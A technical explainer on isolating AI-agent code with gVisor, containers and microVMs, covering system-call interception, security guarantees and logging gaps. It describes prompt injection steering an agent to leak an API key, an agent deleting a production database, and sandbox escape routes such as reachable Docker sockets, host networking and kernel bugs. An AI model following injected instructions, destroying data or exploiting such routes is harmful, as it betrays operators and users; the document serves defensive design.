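# Sandboxing AI-generated code with gVisor and container runtimes: isolation guarantees and gaps in logging

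## Why an agent's code needs a sandbox, and what kinds exist

gVisor is an open-source sandbox, a program that runs other programs while keeping them away from the machine underneath. Operators use it for code they have no good reason to trust, such as a customer's upload or a script that an AI agent has just written. It puts a second kernel, which is itself an ordinary program, between that code and the machine's own Linux kernel. Other sandboxes rely on virtual machines, or on restrictions built into Linux.

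Here, an AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The software around the model gives it a task, carries out the action it chooses, returns the result and repeats. For a coding agent, the actions are mostly file edits and shell commands. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that every one that gives the model autonomy can read, search, edit and execute code. Such agents run tests "with diminishing human oversight" (Rombaut, 2026), so a good deal of code runs before anyone has looked at it.

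### The kernel and system calls

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A program can add numbers or compare strings without the kernel, but to open a file, start another process or send data over a network, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program puts the call's number and arguments in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to a privileged mode and runs the kernel's code, which checks the process's permissions, does the work and returns a result.

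Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the kernel code that handles them has full control of the machine. A bug in that code can let a program do things its permissions forbid. Sandboxes therefore need to protect the host kernel, which is the Linux kernel of the machine they run on.

### Why the code counts as untrusted

An agent's script can do harm without any attacker. Huang's *The Untrusted Tenant* gives an example from the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a production database in the summer of 2025 because the model made a bad decision.

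In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a support ticket or a line in a log file. The model follows them because it does not reliably tell instructions from data, so the code it writes next may in effect be the attacker's. Even if the model behaves well, its script may install a library that someone has tampered with, and the library's code then runs with all the script's permissions. An article in Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, cites as an example the XZ backdoor, which was malicious code hidden in a compression library that many Linux systems trusted.

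When the script starts, the operator usually cannot tell which of these cases applies. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) therefore assumes the worst. Its threat model (a statement of what the attacker controls and what needs protecting) gives the attacker full control of the agent's choices once an injection succeeds, and the paper examines which security controls still hold. This assumption is too pessimistic for most runs, but a limit that stops a hostile script will also stop a careless one. The paper is a design argument and reports no measured attack rates. Its list of things to protect is still useful because it includes the audit trail, the record that ties each action to whoever caused it, as well as the machines, credentials and confidential data.

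### What an ordinary container does

The usual way to confine a program on Linux is to run it in a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of files, processes and the network. The standard program for starting containers, runc, sets up four kinds of restriction, and the host kernel enforces all of them.

Namespaces control what the processes see. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* describes a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that gives the processes inside what appears to be their own copy. There are eight types, including those for process IDs, mount points, network devices and user IDs. Inside a container, a program may have process ID 1 and see only a handful of directories, while the host lists it as process 48,112 among thousands.

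Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources the processes can use, mainly processor time and memory. Without them, a script stuck in an endless loop could starve every other program on the machine.

Capabilities divide the powers of root, the all-powerful Linux administrator account, into separate units that an operator can switch on or off. Linux has had them since version 2.2, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. One lets a process set the system clock, and another lets it reconfigure the network. Their scope varies widely, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the manual says it could plausibly be called "the new root".

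A seccomp filter limits which system calls a process may make. The host kernel checks each call against the filter before acting on it. Docker, which makes a widely used container tool, ships a default filter that blocks around 44 calls and leaves more than 250 open. It describes this filter as "moderately protective".

These restrictions stop a lot, but they all rely on the same kernel that the confined program is calling. The gVisor developers describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". The bug has to be in code that a permitted call can reach, so a tighter filter makes compromise less likely. But a tight filter has to fit a particular program, and the operator writes the filter before the agent has written the script. The operator therefore falls back on a generic filter, which has to leave most of the kernel reachable so that ordinary programs still work.

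Copy Fail, a kernel bug that researchers disclosed in April 2026, meant that code in a default container needed only read access to a file to change the host's cached copy, and the change then reached every other container using that file (Docker, 2026). Docker first tried to block this with its seccomp filter, which can read a call's direct arguments but cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. An older call offered the same operation with its arguments behind such a pointer, so the filter could only block that call outright, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Docker then moved the rule into Linux security modules, which check the operation itself. After a different kernel bug the same year, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* stated that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary".

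### User-space kernels and microVMs

Willison (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, relays Luis Cardoso's classification of sandboxes into four types: containers, user-space kernels, microVMs, and WebAssembly and similar "isolates". Isolates confine code inside a language runtime, which suits programs written for that runtime better than an agent that expects a Linux shell, a compiler and a package manager. Only user-space kernels and microVMs give an agent a Linux environment without direct use of the host kernel.

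A user-space kernel is a program that runs as an ordinary process on the host and handles the sandboxed code's system calls itself. gVisor's user-space kernel, the Sentry, makes a limited set of its own calls to the host kernel when it needs host resources. Operators use it by starting containers with gVisor's runsc instead of runc.

A microVM is a small virtual machine. It runs the code on its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the code's system calls. The processor's virtualization features confine both the code and the guest kernel. Firecracker and Kata Containers are the best-known examples.

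Engineers disagree about what best protects a host. Some favor a user-space kernel, and others favor a virtual machine's hardware boundary. Still others think this choice matters less than what the operator lets the code access, since a script with a database password can do damage from inside either one.

### Three questions, and what a guarantee is

When people ask whether a sandbox is safe, they tend to mix up three questions:

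- Can the code reach the host kernel?
- What has the operator allowed it to touch?
- Who records what it did?

The strength of a sandbox's isolation, the access given to the code inside it, and the records it keeps have to be judged separately. An operator can run a script in a microVM and still give it the credentials for a production system. An ordinary container with no network and no secrets leaks very little unless someone finds a kernel bug. Either setup may leave no record that anyone could use a week later.

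The question about the kernel concerns escape, which happens when sandboxed code gains access to the host, or to another sandbox, that its configuration did not grant. Reading a file in a mount (a host file or directory that the operator has deliberately made available inside the sandbox) is not an escape. The gVisor developers write that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox still has whatever access the sandbox's configuration allows.

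An isolation guarantee must therefore specify both a threat model and a configuration, such as "code that an attacker controls, in a sandbox with these settings, cannot do X". If either is missing, the claim is too vague to check.

gVisor itself shows why both matter. Its quick-test command, runsc do, gives the sandboxed program read access to the host's entire filesystem by default. When Docker or another container manager starts the same runsc, the program sees only the paths that the container's configuration lists. The software is identical, and a claim such as "the code cannot read the host's files" is false in one case and true in the other. On the threat-model side, the gVisor developers exclude attacks of the Spectre kind, in which a program infers secrets from the timing of the processor. They also exclude any attack on the container manager that makes it start a container without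 gVisor in the first place.

### Agent Sandbox

The most visible current use of gVisor for agents is in Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes manages containers in units called pods. It was designed largely for services that run as many identical copies, but according to Kubernetes (2026), each agent needs one long-lived workspace with a stable identity, which may sit idle for hours and then has to resume quickly.

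Kubernetes addresses this need with Agent Sandbox, a formal subproject that Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced that November. Royal (2025), in *Introducing Agent Sandbox*, called kernel-level isolation "non-negotiable" for agents that execute code. Google manages a version called GKE Agent Sandbox for customers of Google Kubernetes Engine, its hosted Kubernetes service. That version became generally available in May 2026. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, reported that the number of sandboxes on the service had grown more than 16-fold in under five months, but did not give the starting number. One cluster can allocate 300 sandboxes a second from a pool of ready ones, and 90% of requests take 200 milliseconds or less. This is fast enough for an operator to give each session a fresh sandbox, so that nothing one user leaves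 behind reaches the next.

Agent Sandbox starts, pauses and deletes sandboxes, but its *Overview* states that it leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The operator chooses the runtime in one field of the pod's configuration, runtimeClassName, as Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows. The starter example in the *Overview* omits this field, so Kubernetes uses the cluster's default runtime, which is ordinarily runc. With runc, the resulting "sandbox" is, despite the name, a container that shares the host kernel.

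To prevent that, the project publishes an optional policy that rejects unsafe configurations before they start. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* requires gVisor, and most of its other rules limit what the code can touch:

- no directories from the host machine's own filesystem
- no access to the host's network interfaces, which also cuts off the local address where programs on a cloud machine can fetch credentials
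- no token for the Kubernetes control system
- no Linux capabilities at all
- a mandatory cap on processor time and memory.

GKE's version also denies network traffic by default, according to Google Cloud, and the operator opens the routes a task needs. These measures address the kernel and access, but none of the policy's 16 rules concerns logging, so a sandbox can satisfy all of them without recording what the agent's code did.

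### An ordinary agent script

A concrete case makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to test a small project and send the results to a reporting service. The operator has mounted a folder into the sandbox that holds the project and the service's API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The agent writes a script that does five things:

1. It reads the API key from the mounted folder (the system calls openat and read).
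2. It starts a child process to run the tests (clone and execve).
3. It deletes a temporary file that the tests left inside the sandbox (unlinkat).
4. It writes a report to the mounted folder (openat and write).
5. It uploads the report to an outside server (socket, connect and sendto).

None of the five steps attacks the sandbox. Under runc, the host kernel handles them all directly. Under gVisor the Sentry handles them, and in a microVM the guest kernel does, though either may then need something from the host to complete them. In all three cases, the tests have run, the report is in the folder and a copy has left the machine.

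Now suppose a prompt injection makes the agent paste the API key into the report. The script makes the same system calls in the same order, and only the bytes it writes and sends differ. A stricter configuration could have blocked the theft by withholding the key or network access, but the user's task needs both.

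## The case for gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor's developers do not claim that it would stop this theft. Their promise concerns the host kernel: whatever the script does, it should not be able to turn a bug in Linux into control of the machine. A virtual machine offers the same kind of protection, and the gVisor developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. Their objection is the price. Each virtual machine reserves memory in advance and boots a complete Linux kernel, which adds up when an operator wants thousands of short-lived sandboxes. gVisor keeps the separate kernel but does not need the virtual machine.

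That separate kernel is called the Sentry, and each sandbox has its own. The developers wrote the Sentry from scratch in Go, with their own versions of Linux's memory management, filesystems, networking, process control and signals. An operator can check that it is there by running dmesg inside the sandbox, which prints the kernel's log. In gVisor, the log contains joke lines such as "Segmenting fault lines...", which the Sentry generates afresh each time.

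### How a system call reaches the Sentry

A program under gVisor still runs directly on the processor, so its arithmetic is not slowed down. gVisor intervenes only when the program makes a system call or triggers a page fault by accessing memory that is not yet available to it. The part of gVisor that catches these events is called a platform. gVisor supports two platforms, Systrap (the default) and KVM.

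Systrap puts seccomp to an unusual use. Besides allowing or blocking a call, a seccomp filter can send the calling thread a signal, which makes the thread jump to a function set up in advance. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, and gVisor's *The systrap platform* describe how this works:

1. The Sentry creates the threads that will run the program. It gives them a very restrictive seccomp filter, a signal handler and a block of memory that they share with the Sentry.
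2. The program executes the processor's system call instruction. The host kernel checks the filter, does not carry out the call, and sends the thread a signal named SIGSYS.
3. The signal handler copies the request into the shared memory and asks the Sentry to deal with it.
4. The Sentry does the work in its own code and hands back the result.
5. The program carries on as if Linux had handled the call.

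The host kernel takes part only by checking a filter and delivering a signal. Its code for opening files or managing sockets never receives the program's arguments.

Signals are slow, so Bogomolov's team added a shortcut for x86-64 processors. Programs there commonly make a system call with two consecutive instructions, a five-byte one that loads the call's number and a two-byte one that makes the call. Together they take up seven bytes, which is just enough room for a jump. When the signal handler finds this pattern, gVisor can overwrite both instructions with a jump to code that sends the request through shared memory, without a signal. The filter stays in force, so a call that misses the shortcut still reaches the Sentry.

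gVisor's KVM platform uses the part of Linux that runs virtual machines on the processor's virtualization hardware. Processors have privilege levels called rings. Kernels run in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3, and a virtual machine has its own set of rings. The sandboxed program runs in the guest's ring 3. According to a reader's comment on LWN's *Updates in container isolation* (2018), the Sentry runs in the guest's ring 0, but from the host's side it runs in ring 3 like any other program. A system call can therefore switch from the program to the Sentry as it would to the kernel in a normal virtual machine. However, the sandbox has no guest Linux, and gVisor does not emulate a disk or network card.

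gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines and Systrap for hosts that are themselves virtual machines, as most cloud hosts are. Operators can swap one for the other without changing the container. The two rely on different parts of the host kernel, though, so a bug in Linux's KVM code matters more to an operator who has chosen that platform. An older platform, ptrace, is still in the source code, but the developers no longer support it.

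### Three calls, worked through

The simplest case is getpid, the system call a process uses to get its own ID number. The Sentry looks up the number in its table of the sandbox's processes and returns it without making a host call. The host's own list of running programs does not show the process. When the agent's script starts a child process for its tests, the Sentry handles clone and execve similarly, updating its own records and loading the new program itself.

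Reading from a pipe, which carries data from one process to another, can involve the host kernel even though both ends are inside the sandbox. The data stays with the Sentry, but a process that reads from an empty pipe has to wait, and the Sentry may need the host to put a thread to sleep until data arrives. To do this, the Sentry's Go runtime calls futex, the Linux call for waiting and waking. The host kernel then receives a futex call, although the script made a read call. Calls made inside the sandbox typically do not match the calls the host receives one to one.

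Opening a file in a mount takes more work, because the file really is on the host. The script does this when it fetches the API key from the project folder. In gVisor's original design the Sentry could not open any host file, so it used the Gofer, a separate process outside the sandbox:

1. The script calls openat, and the Sentry catches the call.
2. The Sentry sends the Gofer a request over a local socket, in a protocol named LISAFS.
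3. The Gofer opens the file, if it lies within what the container may use, and can pass back a file descriptor, a handle to the open file.
4. The Sentry reads and writes through that handle directly on the host, as Google Cloud describes.

The design came from Google's internal systems, where many files were on remote servers and required credentials to open. The developers assume an attacker may take over the Sentry, so they kept the credentials out of it. Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, explains that the design made little sense for runsc, whose files are mounted on the local machine. Each operation still required a round trip to another process.

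Directfs has been the default since June 2023. The Gofer passes the Sentry a descriptor for each mount point at the start, and the Sentry opens the files beneath it with its own openat calls to the host kernel. These calls must include a flag that blocks symbolic links (files that point to another path), and the Sentry cannot use ".." to reach files outside the container's. In Ranjan's tests, looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast, and realistic workloads took 12% less time.

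directfs has a security cost. The Sentry's filter used to refuse all the calls that open files by path and now has to permit some. The Sentry also needs the Gofer's privileges, including one that overrides ordinary file permissions. Ranjan concludes that none of this compromises security, but also writes that gVisor now depends less on its system call filter and more on Linux's filesystem isolation. A bug in that isolation would matter more than it did before.

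At least one gVisor developer has preferred the older arrangement, without directfs, when speed was unimportant. In 2024 Etienne Perot turned directfs off in Dangerzone (2024), a tool for opening suspicious documents safely, because of the openat calls it permits. The project's maintainers turned directfs back on when the change caused trouble on Tails, a privacy-focused Linux system, then turned it off again about three weeks later. directfs still appears to be on by default, since Junior (2026) had to pass a flag to turn it off in August 2026 in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*. An operator running hostile code with few file operations could reasonably turn it off too. Older descriptions of gVisor in which the Sentry cannot open a file at all are accurate only when directfs is off.

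### Network traffic and temporary files

The Sentry has its own network stack, the code that turns a program's connections into packets. When the script uploads its report, the Sentry creates the socket in its own memory, builds the packets and writes them to a virtual Ethernet device. The host kernel forwards the packets but never receives the script's socket or connect call, so the script cannot use those calls to exploit bugs in Linux's socket code. Network rules still apply, and the developers advise operators to set them at the container level.

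A container's root filesystem holds the programs and libraries it starts with and excludes mounts. Since May 2023, runsc has by default covered this filesystem with a writable temporary layer, as Ranjan (2023) explains in *Rootfs Overlay*. The script can create, change and delete files there, and according to gVisor's *Filesystem* the files underneath stay unmodified. If the tests leave a temporary file in the container's /tmp directory, the script deletes it from this layer. The report that the script writes to the project folder lands on the host's disk, because the folder is a mount and mounts normally have no such layer.

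### The limits on the Sentry

The Sentry processes input that attackers can control, and its developers plan for it to be compromised. They restrict it with the same Linux features that ordinary containers use. It runs in its own user namespace with minimal capabilities, and its view of the host's filesystem starts from an empty directory. runsc needs administrator rights at first, mainly to set up the network, but it restarts itself without them before any untrusted code runs.

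A seccomp filter also restricts the Sentry's own system calls. Perot (2024) describes this filter in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* as gVisor's second layer of defense. In the default configuration, it prevents the Sentry from executing a program, creating a socket or connecting to a server on the host. If the Sentry tries a call that is not on the filter's allowlist, the host kernel kills the sandbox. The allowlist had 68 calls in 2019, before gVisor added directfs.

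The filter on gVisor's Sentry can be strict because it only has to allow the system calls the Sentry makes, which its developers know in advance. An ordinary container's filter has to allow for whatever code the agent might write.

Being root inside the sandbox does not change these limits. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) set up three AI agents under gVisor, ran one of them as root, and gave another container every Linux capability. Both grants applied only to resources that the Sentry manages. This is a practical advantage because agents often try to install packages or change system settings.

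### Does an escape really need two flaws?

gVisor's *Security Model* rests on two principles. The Sentry intercepts every call a program makes and handles it with its own code, so nothing passes straight through to the host. And the Sentry's own access to the host is as small as the developers can make it.

gVisor's interception of system calls blocks attacks that use Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux bug from 2016. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to open a particular file in /proc or use a particular ptrace call, then set several threads racing to corrupt memory that belonged to the system. Under gVisor, the Sentry provides its own versions of the /proc files and the ptrace call, so the attempt never reaches the faulty Linux code. The program also cannot reach that code by making the Sentry pass on carefully chosen arguments, because the Sentry makes new calls to the host with its own arguments.

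The Sentry is written in Go, which rules out most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it. The developers keep the little code that bypasses Go's checks in separately named files so that reviewers can find it, and they continuously feed the Sentry malformed input to look for crashes. Logic errors are still possible, but because of the restrictions on the Sentry, an attacker who exploited one would control a process that can do very little on the host.

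The gVisor developers conclude from this that an attacker must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to break out, and that the two share no code. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says only that an escape "usually" requires several exploits, which is more accurate because some routes to the host bypass the Sentry.

The gVisor developers' list of serious vulnerabilities includes two that attackers could exploit from outside the sandbox. In the first, an attacker exploited a race in runc by swapping a symbolic link while runc was preparing a container's files. runsc prepares mounts in a similar way and needed a patch. The attack happened during setup, so it did not have to defeat a running Sentry, and the developers note that a virtual machine would not have prevented it. The second flaw let a malicious container image with GPU support read arbitrary host files. A virtual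 machine would have helped in that case.

Configuration can also remove one of the two layers:

- **Host networking.** For speed, an operator can let programs use Linux's network stack in place of the Sentry's. A flaw in the Linux stack may then be enough for an escape, and the developers say so in their security policy.
- **GPU access.** The Sentry has to relay a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the host kernel. A flaw in the driver can then matter to sandboxed code. The developers' list includes one that exposed other customers' data on shared NVIDIA hardware.
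- **Host sockets.** Docker's control socket accepts commands to start new containers. A script that can reach it can start one without gVisor and leave the sandbox with no exploit at all.
- **Broad mounts.** If the operator mounts the host's configuration directory, the script can read it. gVisor is working as intended.

Operators must choose each of these deliberately, as the gVisor developers stressed when they set out their design principles in 2019. But a choice may affect more containers than the operator intends. In their three-agent demonstration, Perot and Chen installed runsc with support for GPUs, raw network packets and host sockets, and those flags applied to every container that used that installation. They later registered a second version of the runtime for one container with special needs. On a machine that runs many agents, it would be safer to register a second version from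 the start and keep the ordinary one strict.

### What the developers promise and what they exclude

The security policy amounts to a precise guarantee. It covers attackers who already have root inside the sandbox but do not control its configuration. If such an attacker can do any of the following because of a flaw specific to gVisor, the developers treat it as a vulnerability and give it a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw:

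- run code on the host or in another sandbox
- read host files that the configuration does not expose
- send data out by a route that the configuration was meant to close
- crash the host or another sandbox.

An attacker who becomes root inside the sandbox has still not escaped it. gVisor's developers therefore advise operators to run each customer's code in a separate sandbox.

gVisor's developers exclude Spectre-style attacks from its protections because gVisor does not intercept the processor's ordinary instructions. Defenses built into the host kernel still help. Retbleed, a flaw that let programs infer the contents of kernel memory, needed a fix at the processor level. The developers say neither gVisor nor a virtual machine stopped it.

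gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to guard against resource exhaustion. Under the policy, it is not a flaw if one sandbox starves the others when the operator has set no limits, or if a script uses too much memory and crashes its own sandbox.

The developers also exclude flaws in higher layers, such as the container manager containerd. Similarly, the script can attack a vulnerable service on the host's network over a permitted connection without breaking out of the sandbox.

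### Does ordinary software still work?

Programs fail under gVisor if they need a feature that its rewritten kernel, the Sentry, lacks. gVisor's *Applications* says there "always will be" missing features and bugs. In a 2025 Hacker News thread, a user at the cloud company Modal called missing or inaccurate system calls gVisor's "achilles heel", but said a team able to debug a user-space kernel could manage the problem. Many operators don't have such a team. The problem is worse for coding agents than for web services, because nobody knows beforehand which compilers, libraries and test tools an agent will run.

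The best evidence on whether gVisor breaks correct code comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes using gVisor to train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming tasks and test results determine its reward. If the sandbox breaks correct code, the training penalizes the model for a correct solution. Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks under both runc and runsc, and compared how many passed.

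| Collection | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Before the fixes gVisor was 1.6 percentage points behind, or roughly 1,200 cases. SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL account for the whole gap. The failures were bunched in a few software projects, so a single correction sometimes repaired hundreds of cases. (Scores on Multi-SWE-RL are low under both runtimes because Tencent was still adapting its test system to that collection.)

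To find the causes, the engineers set aside the cases that failed under both runtimes and had AI agents analyze the rest, comparing logs with source code. Engineers reviewed the proposed fixes. The causes fell into six groups:

- bugs in gVisor
- missing system calls and system files
- differences in clocks and timers
- race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first
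- differences in the environment, such as blocked network access or the wrong Java version
- faulty tests.

One of the gVisor bugs affected tmux, a terminal program that Tencent's agent containers use. The Sentry's version of the poll call, which waits for activity on open files, overwrote a field that Linux leaves unchanged, so tmux kept looping and used 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. After the fix, it used practically none. Another project failed because gVisor had not implemented copy_file_range, a call for copying data between files. The engineers added it, and more than ten of their fixes are now in gVisor's main version.

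Other failures only looked like gVisor's fault. One Android build often failed under runsc because one part of it deleted a folder while another was still writing there. The build also failed in five of seven runs under runc, which showed that the race existed without gVisor. gVisor's slower system calls had made the race more likely to cause a failure.

Tan and colleagues conclude that gVisor is ready for production, and the results support that conclusion for this kind of work. They are not neutral, however, since they run Tencent's container infrastructure, had already made gVisor the default for these tasks, and published the results on gVisor's own blog. The final lead of 0.13 points over runc also means little. gVisor imitates Linux, so its 1.5-point lead over Linux on SWE-Gym, both before and after the fixes, must come from something other than correctness. The engineers measured the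 improvement on the same cases they had used to find the bugs, so an agent working on unfamiliar software may still run into new ones. The comparison did not test security or speed.

Critics also complain that gVisor is slow, and its developers partly agree. Perot and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* that programs that do a lot of input and output often run slower on a standard installation. Google, Ant Group and Modal reduce the problem with modified Linux kernels, which most users do not have.

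### More features and a new home

In September 2026 the gVisor developers announced that the Sentry could run systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, along with full desktop applications. They added several major kernel interfaces to support this and tested it with Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat images. An agent's sandbox can now be close to a complete Linux machine.

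This is in tension with the project's early principles. In 2019 the gVisor developers wrote that "there are no bugs in unwritten code" and that they would add a feature only if Linux containers needed it. Each new interface is more code that a hostile script can probe, so the Sentry's attack surface has almost certainly grown. The host's exposure may not have, because even if a bug in the new code gives an attacker control of the Sentry, the seccomp filter still limits which host calls the attacker can make. The exposure increases only if a new feature requires the Sentry to make additional host calls. Someone assessing a new release can therefore learn more from changes to the filter than from the number of features.

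On October 2, 2026, Perot and Chen announced that Google was donating gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation subsidiary that also hosts Kubernetes. The foundation had accepted the application four days earlier. Ant Group, Modal and the software company Tines have committed to joining the maintainers, and a later change to voting by organization is meant to stop Google from controlling decisions alone. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in November that the foundation had also accepted Agent Substrate, Google's system for running large numbers of agents that spend most of their time waiting.

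Perot and Chen hope the move will help with gVisor's performance and reputation. Linux's maintainers had turned down kernel changes that would speed up gVisor, on the grounds that it belonged entirely to Google. gVisor does not need hardware virtualization, which security auditors and regulators often treat as a synonym for "secure". Perot and Chen consider that view a mistake and describe gVisor's security as "empirically-equivalent" to that of a virtual machine.

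## The case for a hardware virtual machine

Google Cloud offers both gVisor and microVMs, and its *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* states that a microVM "provides stronger isolation than gVisor sandboxes" because the code runs in a dedicated virtual machine. MicroVM vendors go further, and Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* calls virtual machines "the strongest commodity isolation we have".

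The first argument for a hardware virtual machine is that the software behind a microVM has to reproduce only a handful of simple devices, whereas gVisor has to reproduce the behavior of a few hundred system calls, with all their options and side effects.

### How the processor separates guest and host

Intel and AMD processors have a separate mode for virtual machines. A guest running in this mode gets its own set of rings, so its kernel runs in ring 0 and manages processes and memory as it would on a physical machine. The host keeps control through a second set of page tables, which the processor uses to translate every address that the guest kernel treats as physical into a location in the machine's actual physical memory. Memory that the host leaves out of these tables has no address in the guest, so an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still cannot address the rest of the host's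 memory.

When the agent's script makes a system call, the processor switches from the guest's ring 3 to its ring 0, and the guest kernel handles the call without involving the host kernel. Because nothing has to intercept these calls, Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends microVMs for programs that make very many small system calls.

When the guest needs the host, for example to send a packet or use memory that the host has not yet supplied, the processor pauses the guest, saves its state and switches to the host's code. This switch is called a VM exit. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, handles most exits itself. The main exception, according to *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, is input and output. KVM passes those exits to the virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary host program that starts the microVM and imitates its devices.

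The script's upload shows the whole path:

1. The script calls sendto, and the guest kernel builds a packet with its own network stack.
2. The guest's network driver places the packet in memory that the VMM can also read, then writes to a register of the virtual network card.
3. That write causes a VM exit, and KVM passes the event to the VMM.
4. The VMM takes the packet and hands it to the host kernel through a virtual network interface.
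5. The guest resumes.

As with gVisor, the host kernel only forwards finished packets. The host's process list shows the VMM but none of the programs inside the guest, which limits what a host monitor can record.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker et al., 2020) presents the main benefit of a hardware virtual machine as moving the security boundary from the operating system to the processor and some comparatively simple software. The guest kernel is treated as untrusted from the start, so it can offer every Linux feature without weakening the boundary. Container operators can't do this because they rely on blocking system calls, and the paper cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different calls to run without problems.

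Red Hat tested the separation in July 2026 with a kernel bug that, like Copy Fail, corrupts the host's cached copy of a file. Its engineers ran the same coding agent in three pods. One used Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own virtual machine. Another used OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that restricts an agent's files and network connections but shares the host kernel, and the last used both. The attack compromised the host from the pod with OpenShell alone and failed in the two with a virtual machine. (A simulated data theft succeeded in the pod that had only the virtual machine.)

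Red Hat sells a product based on Kata Containers, but the result is what we would expect from the design. It provides little evidence of how microVMs compare with gVisor, because no pod ran gVisor. Any sandbox with a separate kernel might have stopped the same attack.

### Firecracker

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. Lambda had previously given each customer a separate virtual machine and used containers to isolate that customer's programs from one another. AWS wanted to put thousands of programs from different customers on one physical machine, and many of those programs included arbitrary Linux binaries.

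The usual VMM was QEMU, which had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate over 40 devices. AWS kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of Rust, including automated tests and generated code. Rust, like Go, rules out most memory errors. Firecracker provides a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines and the disk about 1,400.

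Firecracker keeps the interface between guest and host small by giving the guest a virtual disk instead of access to host files. The guest can only read and write numbered blocks on that disk, and its own kernel turns those blocks into files and directories. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because filesystem code is large and complex and sharing a folder would expose more of it. For the agent in the running example, the operator would have to put the project on a disk image and copy the report out afterwards.

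Firecracker's developers also plan for a flaw in the VMM. A wrapper program, the jailer, starts each Firecracker process with its own namespaces, few privileges and access to almost no files. In 2020, the process's seccomp filter allowed 24 system calls, each with limits on its arguments, and 30 specific device-control requests. An attacker who broke out of the guest into the VMM would still be inside that restricted process.

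A Firecracker microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory and starts running the customer's program in under 125 milliseconds. These figures weaken the gVisor project's objection to the overhead of virtual machines, at least when the operator controls the physical machine and uses a minimal guest kernel. AWS was confident enough in the design to move hundreds of thousands of Lambda customers onto it.

### Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor

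Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in its own virtual machine. The operator chooses the VMM, which can be Firecracker, QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Kata's own Dragonball. Containers in the same pod run as ordinary processes on a shared guest kernel, which separates them with namespaces and cgroups, so the hardware boundary is around the pod rather than each container.

GKE's microVMs use Kata with Cloud Hypervisor. Like Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust, and the two share a good deal of code. Its developers aimed for a general-purpose VMM, however, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Kata Containers lists what each one supports:

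| | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Folders shared with the host | No | Yes |
| Adding processors or memory while running | No | Yes |
| Direct access to a host device | No | Yes |
| Kubernetes container features | Partial | Full |

These features make Cloud Hypervisor more convenient for agents. The operator can share the project folder directly, and the report appears on the host as soon as the script writes it. But each feature also gives the guest more host code to attack. When the guest opens a shared file, software on the host must serve the request, much as the Gofer does for gVisor. MicroVM designs therefore expose quite different amounts of host code, so an argument based on Firecracker's four devices does not apply to all of them.

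### Google's comparison

Google's current documentation for GKE compares its two sandbox types:

| | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 200 ms | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Overhead per pod | Varies, with a low base | Fixed: 250 mCPU and 130 MiB |
| Kernel features | A subset of Linux system calls | Full Linux kernel |
| Machine types | Most | Only those with nested virtualization |
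| GPUs and TPUs | Some models | None |
| Privileged containers | No | Yes |

An mCPU is a thousandth of a processor, so every microVM costs a quarter of one before the agent does anything.

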